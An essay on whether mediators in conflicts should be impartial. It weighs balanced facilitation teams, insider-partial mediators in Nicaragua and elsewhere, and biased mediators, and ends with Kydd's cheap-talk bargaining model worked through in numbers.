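Unofficial dialogues often need a moderator's concern for the participants more than formal negotiations do. Saunders, Diamond and colleagues, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, describe meetings meant to change how participants see each other, where people talk about humiliation and grief as well as policy. The moderator needs to understand why people feel like victims and must show that she cares about them. She should "share the experience of the dialogue, not be neutrally detached", but she should not take sides.

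Sympathy has its own risks. A delegate may conclude that a warm facilitator agrees with him, and feel betrayed when he learns that she was just as warm to the other side. Equal concern also gives little guidance when the two sides' interests directly conflict. A facilitator who cares equally about upstream electricity and downstream harvests still does not know whether the reservoir should fill in three years or seven. But she may be better at finding a schedule both sides can accept, because she has learned what each needs.

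### Balancing the team

A single facilitator can find it hard to show equal concern for both sides, and harder still to convince both sides of it. Some organisers have instead sought balance across the team. Each member can have ties and opinions, as long as the others have different ones.

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, had an obvious tie to one side of the conflict he worked on. In *Interaktive Problemlösung*, he begins his account of thirty years of Israeli–Palestinian work with his Jewish family background. He held his first Israeli–Palestinian problem-solving workshop in 1971 with a colleague, Stephen Cohen. In the format he later settled on, three to six Israelis and as many Palestinians first met the organisers separately for four or five hours, then met each other for two and a half days. The organisers, a panel of social scientists, sat with them, set the ground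 rules and commented on the discussion, but did not propose solutions.

Kelman built panels that included both Jewish and Arab members. From 1990 to 1993, he and Nadim Rouhana, a Palestinian social psychologist with Israeli citizenship, ran a continuing workshop in which the same people met repeatedly. The two then chaired a joint working group on Israeli–Palestinian relations, which began in 1994. Several workshop participants later joined official negotiating teams or took government posts.

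A mixed panel could do things that a single detached facilitator could not. Each delegation could see someone on the panel who knew its history from the inside and would notice an insulting question. Panel members could also correct each other. If Kelman summarised a discussion in terms that Palestinians would find slanted, Rouhana could correct the summary before the participants had to object.

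Dialogues between the superpowers had no outsider in charge. The Dartmouth Conference, a series of unofficial meetings between Americans and Soviets (later Russians) that began in 1960, always had a senior chair from each side. A dialogue between Chinese and American institutions that began in 1986 did too. According to Saunders and colleagues, the two Dartmouth moderators together set the agenda, enforced the ground rules, drew out the main ideas and reported to governments where appropriate.

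These examples caused a disagreement about how to define the field. Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, defines it as requiring an "impartial third party of social scientist-practitioners". Saunders and colleagues reject that requirement, partly because it would exclude the Dartmouth Conference. They also think such dialogues will never spread widely if only trained social scientists can run them, and they accept that letting other people run them will mean losing some expertise.

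The Inter-Tajik Dialogue combined the two approaches. Tajikistan fell into civil war in 1992, soon after it became independent of the Soviet Union. In March 1993 a task force of the Dartmouth Conference brought members of the rival factions together in Moscow. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat who had worked on the Egyptian–Israeli negotiations of the 1970s, moderated with a Russian scholar, Gennady Chufrin, and a small team from both countries. They were outsiders to the Tajiks but hardly detached, since Russia had troops in Tajikistan and supported the government.

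The pairing was meant to make the invitation acceptable. Saunders later recalled that the Tajiks would not have accepted an invitation from an American or a Russian organisation alone, but were willing to accept a joint one. Neither opposition members who distrusted Moscow nor government supporters who distrusted Washington would face a meeting run only by the side they distrusted. It probably helped that the Americans and Russians had worked together for years, because arguing in front of the participants would have created a second conflict to manage.

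The group met more than twenty times in six years. Saunders and colleagues, describing their own work, report that it produced ten joint memoranda in twenty meetings, and that some of its members took part in the official negotiations and in the commission that oversaw national reconciliation. The government and the opposition signed a UN-mediated peace agreement in 1997. Russia and Iran had both pressed for it, so nobody can say how much the dialogue contributed, and Saunders and colleagues admit that credit is difficult to assign. The Tajik case is good evidence that a jointly run team can keep enemies talking through a civil war, but weaker evidence that the team's balance was the reason, because no similar group met under a single facilitator for comparison.

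Balanced teams can also have problems. Two organisers of different nationalities may agree on how the conflict should end, leaving the panel without a balance of views. A hardliner on either side might see them as two moderates. The United Nations has other concerns about joint mediation. It describes the results of joint efforts by international organisations as mixed and prefers a single lead mediator from one organisation. With two, the parties may seek out the one they prefer or hear inconsistent messages. The UN also warns that groups of outside supporters can reproduce the conflict among themselves. These are mainly problems for official mediators backed by rival organisations, but a mixed panel of scholars could have them on a smaller scale.

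### When the sides are unequal

A more basic criticism came from within Kelman's own circle. In the mid-1990s, Rouhana and Susan Korper argued that a third party who treats unequal groups equally can end up helping the stronger one. Their objection is to even-handedness itself, so it applies to facilitators with open commitments as much as to neutral ones.

Their argument starts from what each group wants out of a meeting. Members of the stronger group tend to be fairly comfortable with the existing situation and would like better relations within it, so they want to talk about misunderstandings, fears and stereotypes. Members of the weaker group want to talk about land, rights and power because they want the situation to change. A workshop about mutual understanding gives the stronger group most of what it came for. If the facilitator also treats every grievance as equivalent to one on the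 other side, the discussion implies that the two groups are equally responsible for the conflict and equally able to resolve it.

Suppose that the upstream state in the river dispute finishes its dam and starts filling the reservoir during the talks. The facilitator gives both delegations equal speaking time and respect. Meanwhile, the reservoir keeps filling, and the upstream government can tell its critics abroad that it is engaged in dialogue. The facilitator has done nothing unfair in the room, but the downstream state would have been better off with shorter talks or none.

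The arms embargo during the Bosnian war is an example of an equal rule with unequal effects, although it did not involve facilitators. The Security Council imposed the embargo on the whole of Yugoslavia, but the Bosnian Serbs already had heavy weapons and the Bosnian government had few. According to the United Nations report on Srebrenica, the embargo did little more than freeze that imbalance in place.

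Kelman replied that treating the parties as equals inside a workshop does not imply that they are equal outside it. He acknowledged in his ground rules that the parties differed in power and in moral position, and participants could discuss both. Each side had an equal right to serious consideration of its needs and fears. Israelis could not dismiss a Palestinian concern on the grounds that Palestinians were too weak to insist on it, and Palestinians could not dismiss an Israeli concern because they saw Israelis as the oppressors. This may benefit the weaker side, since in official negotiations the stronger side can often ignore what it does not want to hear.

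This answers the complaint about false symmetry, as long as the facilitator enforces the rule and lets people talk about power, but not the complaint about time, because the reservoir keeps filling however respectfully each side is heard. A facilitator could ask the upstream state to pause the filling during the talks, but that would be asking only one side for a concession.

Another reply is that fair treatment does not have to be identical. The United Nations tells its mediators to work out which parties need help to negotiate and to make that help easier to get. The river facilitator might find a hydrological modeller for the downstream delegation if the upstream delegation already has six. This would help with the downstream delegation's lack of expertise, but it would do much less about the upstream state's control of the river.

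Curle went further in *Making Peace* (1971), arguing that when a relationship is very unequal, the weaker side first needs to become aware of its position and then confront the stronger one. Bargaining and conciliation should come later, when the two are closer to equal. Curle agreed with most of what Rouhana and Korper would later argue, and turned it into advice about timing. That advice is hard to follow when confrontation would mean war or when the weaker side would lose.

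Rouhana did not give up on workshops. Saunders and colleagues quote his accompanying chapter, in which he aims to "increase confidence in this approach" by holding it to the same standards of scrutiny as other fields. The objection also does not show that facilitators should always favour the weaker side. Brahimi's panel was concerned with aggressors and victims, and a weak party can be an aggressor. A facilitator who wants to correct an imbalance has to decide how large it is and whether it is unjust, and the two delegations will probably disagree about both.

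The stronger side's consent also limits how far a facilitator can correct the imbalance between the parties. The upstream delegation might tolerate an extra modeller for its opponents, and perhaps a session on who controls the river. But if the facilitator spends her evenings coaching the downstream delegates, the upstream side can leave the talks and keep filling the reservoir.

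## The case for insider-partial mediators

Kelman and Saunders both worked with organisers who had ties to the conflict, and they balanced those ties across a team. In *Mediating Conflict in Central America* (1991), the American sociologists Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach argued that a tie can be the main reason people accept a mediator. They studied the Central American peace process of the late 1980s, and Lederach had worked on one of its mediation teams.

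### Trust built through relationships

The argument rests on *confianza*, a Spanish word for trust or confidence. Here it means the trust people have in someone they have known and dealt with for years. A professional mediator from abroad may have none of this trust, even with excellent references.

According to Wehr and Lederach, the importance of confianza in Central American societies produces the insider-partial mediator, who comes from within the conflict. This mediator's authority comes from a personal connection with the parties that exists before the talks and continues after them. Wehr and Lederach consider the outsider-neutral mediator, whose authority comes from distance and a professional role, typical of post-industrial societies. When the talks end, the insider has to live among the people who signed the agreement or went back to fighting, while the outsider can go home.

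In the river dispute, the insider might be a retired engineer from the upstream state who for twenty years phoned her downstream counterparts whenever a flood was coming. The downstream delegation knows that she wants her own country to have the electricity, but also that her warnings were accurate and that she once gave one against her ministry's wishes.

"Partial" is a slightly misleading word for an insider-partial mediator. In *Conflict Management in Other Countries*, Lederach has since explained it as meaning part of the network, an insider and someone to be trusted. The word describes the mediator's ties, so she could still be impartial.

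Wehr and Lederach recommended teams that include both insiders and outsiders, particularly in developing countries. They reasoned that insiders know the conflict and stay involved in it, while outsiders are more objective and have no connection to the parties.

### Óscar Arias and the Esquipulas agreement

In the 1980s Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government was fighting the Contras, US-armed rebels who operated largely from Honduras. El Salvador and Guatemala also had civil wars. Mexico, Panama, Colombia and Venezuela mediated for three years as the Contadora group, without bringing peace. Suárez (2025), in *The Central American Formula*, thinks the group had less influence because people did not see it as impartial, even though its members came from outside the region.

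Óscar Arias, who became president of Costa Rica in 1986, was closer to the conflict. His predecessor had let the United States use Costa Rican territory against Nicaragua, and Nicaragua had sued Costa Rica at the International Court of Justice. Arias also had a stake, since he believed a violent Central America would not attract the investment Costa Rica needed. And he would have to sign any agreement himself, so he was a negotiator as well as a mediator.

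Nicaragua accepted Arias partly because he had distanced Costa Rica from the American war effort and returned it to its traditional neutrality. In February 1987 he presented his peace plan to the other Central American presidents without inviting Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega. He then went to Managua and assured Ortega's cabinet that he wanted to democratise Nicaragua, not isolate it. In Washington he argued that the United States could justifiably return to coercion if the Sandinistas broke their promises. When the Reagan administration released its own plan shortly before the decisive summit, Arias persuaded the other presidents not to let Washington take over the process.

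The five presidents signed the Esquipulas II agreement in August 1987. They promised ceasefires, amnesties, free elections and an end to helping rebels in each other's countries, and they created an international commission to check compliance. But the rebel armies had not signed, and in 1989 the Contras gave this as a reason for refusing to demobilise. The commission lasted only until January 1988. Honduras and Nicaragua kept quarrelling over a lawsuit. The presidents needed five more summits and almost three years to carry out the agreement.

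Arias had a tie to the conflict and a stake in the result, which he would have to live with, but he is a weaker example of confianza. Suárez describes him as drawing on Costa Rica's status as a neutral country without an army, which is closer to an outsider's authority. Although he was an insider in the region, he was something of an outsider to the war inside Nicaragua.

### The Moravian Church and Yatama

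Wehr and Lederach's main example of confianza is a smaller war on Nicaragua's Caribbean coast. The Miskito and other Indigenous peoples there are mostly Protestant and had long distrusted the Spanish-speaking, Catholic capital. According to Mehuron's *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace* (1991), fighting broke out in 1981. The Sandinistas removed whole border villages and relocated nearly 20,000 people, and another 30,000 fled to Honduras. The Indigenous rebels, whose movement became known as Yatama, wanted self-government and had a low opinion of the Contras.

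After Esquipulas II, Yatama's leaders asked the Moravian Church, the main church on the coast, to open a channel to the government. They turned in particular to its leader, Andy Shogreen. The church had a tie to the rebels, since most of the Moravians involved came from the same peoples as the rebel leaders, according to Global Peace Warriors' *John Paul Lederach*.

The Sandinistas accepted the Moravians because the two had built good relations in the early 1980s. They also trusted Gustavo Parajón, a Baptist pastor who joined the mediation as head of CEPAD, a Protestant relief organisation. Parajón's tie to the government was visible enough that American officials attacked it in a 1984 report, quoted in Peace History's *The Politics of Transnational Solidarity*, which called him and a colleague "fervent spokesmen of Sandinista propaganda". The officials were not impartial, since their own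 government was arming the Contras, but people on the coast would also have known that Parajón was not a distant neutral.

Yatama and the government first met face to face in January 1988 and agreed to stop "offensive military action". Lederach recalled that they avoided the word "ceasefire", which let them move on to other concerns. They set up a Conciliation Commission made up of the Moravian Church's governing board and CEPAD. Lederach, the only foreigner on the mediation team, served as its technical assistant and carried messages between the rebels and the interior minister, Tomás Borge. The work was dangerous, and Lederach was among those hurt in a riot. The talks broke down three times before the sides agreed on a "procedural" ceasefire later that year. The exiled leaders then came home to take part in the 1990 elections.

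The agreement did not bring in every fighter. According to Envío's *Waging Peace* (1989), an article in a Nicaraguan magazine sympathetic to the revolution, the peace on the coast rested on some twenty accords signed over three years. Village commissions, whose members talked to their own armed relatives, helped bring about most of the ceasefires with breakaway groups. In November 1988, five commanders and about 250 fighters signed one of these accords, which let some of them keep their guns as a local militia. About 300 others remained in Honduras.

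The villagers were insiders too, so the local accords support Wehr and Lederach's general idea. But the accords make it harder to tell how much the church leaders' mediation achieved. The Sandinistas had also admitted by then that their policy on the coast had been a mistake, which would have made any mediator's job easier.

### Cardinal Obando and the Contras

Miguel Obando y Bravo, the Catholic archbishop of Managua, was tied more closely to one side. Sandinista officials called him the "Contra cardinal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obando Was Critic of Sandinistas*. He had spoken out against conscription and Marxist teaching in schools, and he refused to condemn American aid to the Contras, who put his image on their posters. The government had shut down the Catholic radio station and expelled his spokesman.

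In late 1987 the same government asked Obando to mediate ceasefire talks with the Contras. He had already negotiated the exchange of Sandinista hostages for prisoners, including Ortega, in 1974 and 1978, when the Sandinistas were still guerrillas. He let neither side change a demand once it had made it. In 1974 the Sandinistas realised too late that they had left a man off their list, and he spent two more years in jail because Obando refused to add him.

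The government probably also wanted Obando because of his tie to the Contras. Most Nicaraguans were Catholic and the Contras revered him, so he had a better chance than anyone else of persuading them to accept a ceasefire. One Contra leader said he was willing to accept any recommendation Obando made.

The first talks, in December 1987, did not produce even a Christmas truce. In February 1988 Obando surprised both delegations with a proposal, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Nicaragua Cease-Fire Talks Suspended; Future in Limbo*. The government would free all political prisoners, allow full press freedom, discuss reforms with the opposition and reconsider conscription. The Contras would gather in fixed zones for a 30-day ceasefire. The proposal brought much of the Contras' agenda into talks that the Sandinistas had wanted to limit to the technical details of a ceasefire, although the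 Contras disliked the zones.

Obando suspended the talks the next day and implicitly blamed the Sandinistas. They replied that he had stopped before they could answer, and endorsed the plan that afternoon. A bishop on the mediation team said the Sandinistas had told Obando that morning that they did not want to discuss the plan. Soon afterwards, Obando criticised the government in a homily for blocking his mediation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Obando Assails Sandinistas for Stalling Talks* reported.

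The Nicaraguan government dismissed Cardinal Miguel Obando y Bravo as mediator for siding with the Contras over the agenda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicaragua Foes Meet, Call Truce*. When the two sides met in the border village of Sapoá in March 1988, he led a prayer and attended as a witness alongside the secretary general of the Organization of American States. The government and the Contras agreed to halt offensive operations for 60 days in the *Acuerdo entre el Gobierno Constitucional de Nicaragua y la Resistencia Nicaragüense* (1988).

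This breakthrough came after Obando had stopped mediating, and other causes probably mattered more than his mediation. Better Evidence Project's *Ending The Armed Conflict In Nicaragua* attributes the breakthrough to the Contras' loss of American support the month before. The Contras left the negotiations in June, and the war continued at a lower level.

Obando was still of some use, though. The Sapoá accord gave him one of the two seats on the commission that would verify it. In April 1990, after the Sandinistas had lost the election, the government and the Contras signed a definitive ceasefire under his auspices, according to the *Effective and Definitive Ceasefire Agreement* (1990) in PA-X, a database of peace agreements. Yatama's Atlantic Front signed its own definitive ceasefire the same day, also under Obando. The Sandinistas no longer trusted him to set an agenda, but they could still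 accept him as a sponsor for terms they had agreed to.

### When people tolerate a partial mediator

The Nicaraguan cases suggest that people will tolerate a mediator's partiality if they know about it in advance and the mediator has to live with the result. It also helps if each side has its own trusted person on the mediating team, or if one mediator has ties to both sides.

If everyone knows about a mediator's ties to one side from the start, those ties cannot be revealed halfway through the talks and cast doubt on every earlier decision. When Obando proposed an amnesty, the Sandinistas already knew where his sympathies lay and could judge the proposal accordingly. Such openness does not fully answer Stulberg's objection that parties would tell a partial mediator less. The Sandinistas, for example, presumably did not tell Obando how much they would concede on conscription.

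A mediation team deals with that problem better when each side has a member it trusts. A Yatama commander could confide in Shogreen, and Borge could confide in Parajón. The two churchmen then had to trust each other, but they shared a faith and had no army to protect. Obando's team included a bishop close to him but apparently nobody the Sandinistas trusted as they did Parajón.

Espiau, in *Internal and partial mediation*, describes a similar pair in Northern Ireland, the Catholic priest Alec Reid and the Protestant minister Harold Good. Each worked to persuade his own community to commit to exclusively peaceful politics. They kept in touch with each other, and the British and Irish governments later named them as witnesses when the paramilitaries gave up their weapons. Espiau argues that mediators like these share their community's political aims but disagree with its strategy, so they can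 tell it things it would not accept from a stranger. He thinks a network of such people can be more impartial than a single outsider.

Insider-partial mediators have a reason to be careful because they have to live with the result. They may lose relatives if they arrange a bad ceasefire, while a foreign mediator may lose some professional standing. Obando once remarked privately that he and Ortega might still be in their jobs long after Arias and Reagan had left theirs.

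But a mediator who has to live under one side's rule also has a reason to please that side. One European ambassador thought Obando's first interest was his church's survival, and that he might press the Contras to accept any reasonable offer the Sandinistas made. In the river dispute, the retired engineer's pension comes from the upstream government, so the downstream delegation would need to ask whether she could risk annoying that government.

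### Later research on insiders

The main statistical evidence comes from *Peace from the Inside* (Svensson and Lindgren, 2013), a study of mediation in unarmed popular uprisings from 1970 to 2006. Svensson and Lindgren found that insider-partial mediators significantly increased the likelihood of a negotiated agreement. They suggest that insiders help with a lack of reliable information, which can prevent a bargain even when both sides would accept the same terms.

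Outsiders tend to get the hardest conflicts and insiders the less severe ones, so a simple comparison would make insiders look more effective than they are. Svensson and Lindgren controlled for this, and the result held. But such controls can adjust only for differences that researchers measure, and insiders were much less active in armed insurrections. The finding is therefore weak evidence about wars like the one between the Sandinistas and the Contras. It also concerns mediators who were both insiders and partial, so it cannot show which quality helped.

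That distinction matters because many of the people organisations now call insider mediators are not very partial. Dziatkowiec (2017), in *The Inside Story*, interviewed seven of them at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private organisation in Geneva that mediates in armed conflicts. The Centre looks for people with a strong connection to the country but typically no affiliation with its main political or military actors, a profile Obando would not have fitted. Nilar Oo, who worked on the peace process in Myanmar, had never belonged to a political movement. Abdelkader Sidibe came from a community that had not been a key actor in Mali's war.

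Most of the interviewees described staying impartial as constant work on small things:

- Shienny Angelita, who worked in Indonesia and East Timor, gives each side equal time and the same quality of advice, and passes the same messages to everyone.
- Alice Nderitu of Kenya takes other mediators along as witnesses if one party asks to see her, and avoids clothes that people might associate with a side.
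- David Lambo of Nigeria would not sit with any of the parties at lunch after a heated session.

Nderitu admitted that "deep down, you know who has the better case". In her notebook, she keeps and rereads a question about what would be best for the people. This habit is close to the self-restraint that Stulberg asked of mediators.

Naoufel Omeyya Seddik, a former opposition activist in Tunisia, thinks that mediators can stay impartial if they are open about their position from the start, and that those who claim to be neutral are not being honest. In Tunisia, he and his colleagues sometimes argued for one option over another, explained why, and stressed that the parties had to decide. In 2014, after talks he helped facilitate, 23 Tunisian parties signed a code of conduct for the coming elections.

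These interviews are a good source on technique but a poor one on results. The Centre published them to celebrate the interviewees, all of whom it employed, so it had little reason to dwell on failures.

Much of the recent work also comes from organisations that support insiders. Sørbøe (2025), in *Bridging the Tracks*, studied religious and traditional leaders who mediate in African conflicts. The Network for Religious and Traditional Peacemakers commissioned the study and summarised it in *New Research Highlights the Critical Role of Tradition and Faith-Oriented Insider Mediators* (2026). Sørbøe found that these leaders often connect communities with decision-makers, but that political gatekeeping, token invitations and a professional bias towards formal methods limit their part in official talks. Sørbøe recommends giving them more money and formal roles, while accepting that they cannot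 replace professional mediators.

The UN Development Programme's *Insider Mediation* (2025), which covers Sudan, Lebanon and Jordan, was more critical of the support that insiders receive. It concluded that this support had often reflected what donors had to offer and had not connected isolated projects to wider peace efforts. Two of the three countries slid into active conflict while the agency's own project was running, between 2022 and 2024. Local mediators could hardly have prevented that, but it shows how little they can do when larger forces are driving a country to war.

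### Who counts as an insider

Whether someone is an insider depends on the observer's perspective. Lazaro Sumbeiywo, a Kenyan general, was an outsider when he mediated between north and south Sudan, and an insider when he later supported Kofi Annan's mediation in Kenya. Lambo pointed out that Nigerians from another part of the country can seem like either insiders or outsiders. He wondered whether empathy and impartiality make someone an insider more than ethnicity does. If so, the term "insider" does little to distinguish such a person from a good outsider.

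Well-placed insiders can be hard to identify. The United States Institute of Peace (2022), which compiled data on mediation in African nonviolent campaigns from 1945 to 2013, listed this difficulty among the main challenges. A government will tend to suggest insiders it is comfortable with, and a convener from abroad may not know enough to object.

### Pressure and danger

Unlike outsiders, insiders usually cannot leave if the parties turn on them. In East Timor, a rebel leader threatened to kill Angelita and her colleagues because he thought they were siding with the government, while senior officials accused them of being close to the rebels. They responded by travelling without security to show that they trusted both sides, which worked but could easily have got them killed.

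An insider's own side can also object to any fair treatment of the other side. Obando chaired Nicaragua's National Reconciliation Commission, and when it drafted a statement recognising steps taken to comply with the peace accord, some opposition leaders urged him not to sign. He signed anyway, though a less powerful person might have given in.

Some tasks are safer for outsiders. Nderitu said that an outsider could ask South Sudan's leaders what their war was really about, while an insider would have trouble asking anything that sounded like criticism. Angelita found that armed groups often preferred outsiders because they could give the talks international credibility.

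### The cases that did not become famous

Writers on insider mediation tend to cite successful examples, such as Arias, Reid and Good, and the Moravians. Nicaragua's local peace commissions are a fairer test, because nobody selected them for their results. Nicaraguans formed more than 250 commissions after Esquipulas II, usually led by a priest or pastor. Members included farmers, Red Cross workers and opposition politicians.

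Envío found that by the end of 1988 the commissions had protected people who accepted amnesty, obtained the release of some detainees and occasionally persuaded the Contras to free someone they had kidnapped. But most commissions away from the Caribbean coast had slowed down or stopped, and few had made progress towards a local ceasefire. In one town, a commission was too frightened to accompany women who were looking for relatives among the Contras. Elsewhere, members needed armed government supporters to escort them to meetings, which made it hard to win the Contras' confidence.

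Some insiders also had private reasons to take part. In the Nueva Guinea area, commission members were exempt from conscription, and the commissions filled with inactive members until the organisers cut each one to four to six people.

Obando's tie may have affected the commissions as well. His bishops' conference objected to the commissions calling on the Contras to lay down their arms, and the national commission he chaired then told them not to actively promote amnesty. Parajón, who also sat on the national commission, thought each local commission should decide for itself. Obando may have sincerely believed that a negotiated ceasefire should come first, but the instruction also suited the Contra leaders, who were trying to stop their troops from deserting.

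The commissions on the coast did better, although both regions relied on local people whom their neighbours knew. According to Envío, this was because the government considered the Indigenous peoples' demands legitimate and could offer them autonomy, while it thought the Contras simply wanted to overthrow it. The magazine's sympathies probably coloured its account of the Contras, but the comparison still suggests that confianza works best when the parties have something to trade.

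### Beyond close-knit societies

Wehr and Lederach linked confianza to Central American culture, and it is unclear how widely the idea applies elsewhere. Espiau sees no good reason to limit it to one region. He cites a 2009 study that documented insider mediators in places as different as Nepal, Burundi and Switzerland. Northern Ireland shows that they can also be influential in a rich industrial society, although its communities are small and its churches had unusual authority.

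That authority may be important. Dziatkowiec cites Svensson and Lindgren's finding that more than 80% of insider mediators were religious in character. The recent evidence from Africa also concerns local disputes. *Scaling What Works* (Olawole, Gang and Amollo, 2026) reports that community-based mediation there markedly reduces triggers of violence such as competition for land and water and mistrust between religious groups. The people in those disputes often know each other, or at least know the same elders.

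Officials of rival states usually have no church or village in common, but they can develop something like confianza by working together for long enough, as the American and Russian organisers of the Dartmouth Conference did over several decades. Training does not replace that experience. *Advancing peacebuilding* (2025) describes an annual course, run by the Dutch institute Clingendael with the UN Development Programme, that prepares insider mediators to train others. Such a course could teach the retired engineer to chair a meeting. But if the two river states had never shared flood warnings, the downstream delegation would have no reason to trust her over any other upstream official.

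## The case for mediators who favour one side

A party may accept a mediator it does not trust if that mediator can get concessions from the other side. Suppose a foreign government allied with the upstream state is lending it the money for its dam. This government wants the dam to succeed, but it could also withhold the next loan instalment until the upstream state agrees to fill the reservoir more slowly. The downstream state might prefer this government to any retired engineer or visiting professor, who could only ask the upstream state to slow the filling.

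The political scientists Saadia Touval and I. William Zartman made the best-known version of this argument. Touval wrote in 1975 that mediators do not need to be impartial to be accepted or to succeed. In 1989 he and Zartman added that mediators are rarely indifferent to the terms of a settlement, and that even those who want peace in general try to avoid terms that hurt their own interests. They called leverage "the ticket to mediation", a phrase Kydd quotes in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003).

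A biased mediator often has the most leverage over the side it favours, which may depend on it for money, weapons or diplomatic support. The mediator can influence that side by giving or withholding this help. The other side puts up with the bias to benefit from that influence.

For this reason, Egypt accepted the United States, Israel's main supporter, as a mediator after the 1973 war between Egypt and Israel. In Kydd's account, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger also wanted Egypt to recover the Sinai peninsula, because this would help the United States win Egypt as an ally and weaken Soviet influence in the region.

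A mediator that can press the side it favours may still decide not to. If the lender in the river dispute cares more about its alliance than about an agreement, the downstream state has only added a second opponent to the talks. Touval and Zartman's argument is therefore strongest when the mediator badly wants a settlement, as Kissinger did.

The argument also depends on power, which is why Princen and others thought weak mediators should be neutral. Kydd disagrees, arguing that even a mediator that only provides information must sometimes favour the side it is talking to.

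### Haig in the Falklands and Chernomyrdin in Kosovo

Kydd begins with two mediators who gave similar warnings and got opposite results.

In 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. The US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. He later wrote that his sympathy was with the British, but that "the honest broker must, above all, be neutral". In a final attempt to persuade the Argentine leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, Haig sent an envoy to tell him in Spanish that the British would fight if there was no settlement, and that the United States would support them. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The British did fight, and Argentina lost the war.

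In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia in response to its campaign against the Albanians of Kosovo. President Clinton had ruled out a ground invasion at the start, so the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, had some reason to think NATO would go no further than bombing. In June the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. A Russian source later said the Russians had told Milošević to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms, which Kydd's 2002 draft of *Which Side Are You On?* describes as only slightly better than those he had rejected earlier that year.

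Kydd thinks Milošević believed the warning because Russia was on his side. Russia did not want Serbia to give up more than necessary, so it had no reason to exaggerate the danger. Haig wanted Argentina to leave the islands, and he would have had a reason to say that the British would fight even if he doubted it, so Galtieri could learn nothing from hearing him say it.

The two cases differed in other ways too. NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months, while British troops had not yet landed when Haig's envoy met Galtieri. Chernomyrdin presented the terms with Finland's president, Martti Ahtisaari, who was not Serbia's friend. Kydd cites a counterargument by Andrew Stigler, who thinks that Russia's preferences no longer matched Milošević's and that the threat of invasion was not important. If Milošević gave in because he was losing Russia's support, the Serbian case fits Touval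 and Zartman's argument about leverage better than Kydd's argument about information.

### Cheap talk

Kydd treats a mediator's warning as what economists call cheap talk. Cheap talk does not directly change what anyone gains or loses, so it can affect the outcome only by changing what the listener believes. A costly signal, such as mobilising an army, is more convincing because it costs money and increases the risk of war.

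Cheap talk works well when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Two friends arranging to meet have no reason to lie about where they will be. It can also work when the speaker does not care what the listener does. If you ask a stranger the time, she gains nothing by misleading you.

In bargaining, a state that is ready to fight will say so, but a state that is bluffing will say the same thing, so the other side learns nothing from the claim. A mediator does not automatically solve this problem. If the parties knew that she would believe them and that their opponent would believe her, each would tell her that it was ready to fight. Kydd therefore assumes that she has some information of her own, perhaps from research, other contacts or an intelligence service.

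Kydd argues that a neutral mediator, unlike the stranger with the watch, has a reason to lie about British resolve. She does not care who gets the islands, but she does want to avoid a war, and a lie might help.

### Kydd's model, with numbers

In Kydd's model, two sides bargain over something worth 1 in total. One side, here called the holder, already has most of it and would rather keep its share than fight. The other, the challenger, might be willing to fight for more. After Argentina invaded the Falklands, it was the holder and Britain was the challenger.

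Kydd illustrates the model with these numbers:

- The holder currently has a share of 0.6.
- If the sides fight, the holder has a 0.4 chance of winning everything. Fighting costs it 0.3, so it expects to end up with 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.
- The challenger has a 0.6 chance of winning. Its cost of fighting, *c*, could be anything from 0 to 0.4, with every value equally likely. Only the challenger knows what it is.

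The holder proposes to keep a share *x* and give the rest to the challenger. The challenger can accept 1 − *x* or fight for an expected 0.6 − *c*, where *c* is its cost of fighting, so it accepts if *x* is no more than 0.4 + *c*. If the holder proposes to keep 0.6, the challenger fights if its cost is below 0.2 and accepts if its cost is above 0.2. At the start, these two cases are equally likely.

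If the holder knew *c*, it could concede just enough to avoid a fight. Because it does not, it runs a greater risk the more it keeps. Without a mediator's help, the challenger refuses with probability (*x* − 0.4)/0.4, where *x* is the amount the holder keeps. The holder does best by keeping 0.45, which carries a 12.5% risk of conflict.

Now suppose a mediator gets a hint, which is right 60% of the time, about whether the challenger's cost is above or below 0.2. The hint suggests that the cost is above 0.2 and the challenger probably will not fight, so the mediator now thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is above 0.2.

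If she reports this truthfully and the holder believes her, the holder puts the chance of refusal at 2(*x* − 0.4). Its expected payoff is then:

[1 − 2(*x* − 0.4)] × *x* + 2(*x* − 0.4) × 0.1

This is highest when *x* = 0.50. The mediator's honesty has made the holder bolder, and the risk of conflict is 2 × 0.10, or 20%.

If the mediator lies and says that the challenger will probably fight, the holder instead puts the chance of refusal at 3(*x* − 0.4), so it concedes more and keeps only about 0.417. The mediator knows that her real hint was reassuring, so she puts the risk of conflict at 2(*x* − 0.4), or about 3%.

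The table also shows what happens if her hint is that the challenger probably will fight.

| Mediator's hint | What she reports | Share the holder keeps | Risk of conflict, as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably won't fight | The truth | 0.50 | 20% |
| Probably won't fight | A lie | 0.417 | 3.3% |
| Probably will fight | The truth | 0.417 | 5% |
| Probably will fight | A lie | 0.50 | 30% |

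A mediator who wants only peace will say "they will probably fight" in both cases, even when it is false, because conflict is always less likely if the holder believes her. The holder can work this out, so it ignores her and keeps 0.45, as it would have without her.

### How much bias honesty requires

Kydd measures a mediator's bias by the weight the mediator puts on the holder's share. The holder's own weight is 1. A mediator who does not care how the sides divide the prize has a weight of 0, and one who favours the challenger has a negative weight. In the example, the mediator also loses 0.3 if there is a conflict, as the holder does.

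When the hint is reassuring, telling the truth raises the holder's expected share by 0.0639, after allowing for the chance of a fight. It also raises the risk of conflict by 16.7 percentage points, which lowers the mediator's payoff by 0.167 × 0.3 = 0.05. She will tell the truth only if she values the extra share at more than 0.05, so the weight she puts on the holder's share must be above 0.05/0.0639, or about 0.78.

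When the hint is alarming, the mediator may instead be tempted to hide the danger. Doing so would raise the holder's expected share by 0.0542, but it would also raise the risk of conflict by 25 percentage points, which would lower her utility by 0.075. She stays honest as long as the weight she puts on the holder's share is below 0.075/0.0542, or about 1.38. A mediator above this limit, whom Kydd calls "more royalist than the king", would encourage the holder to take risks that the holder itself would not want to take.

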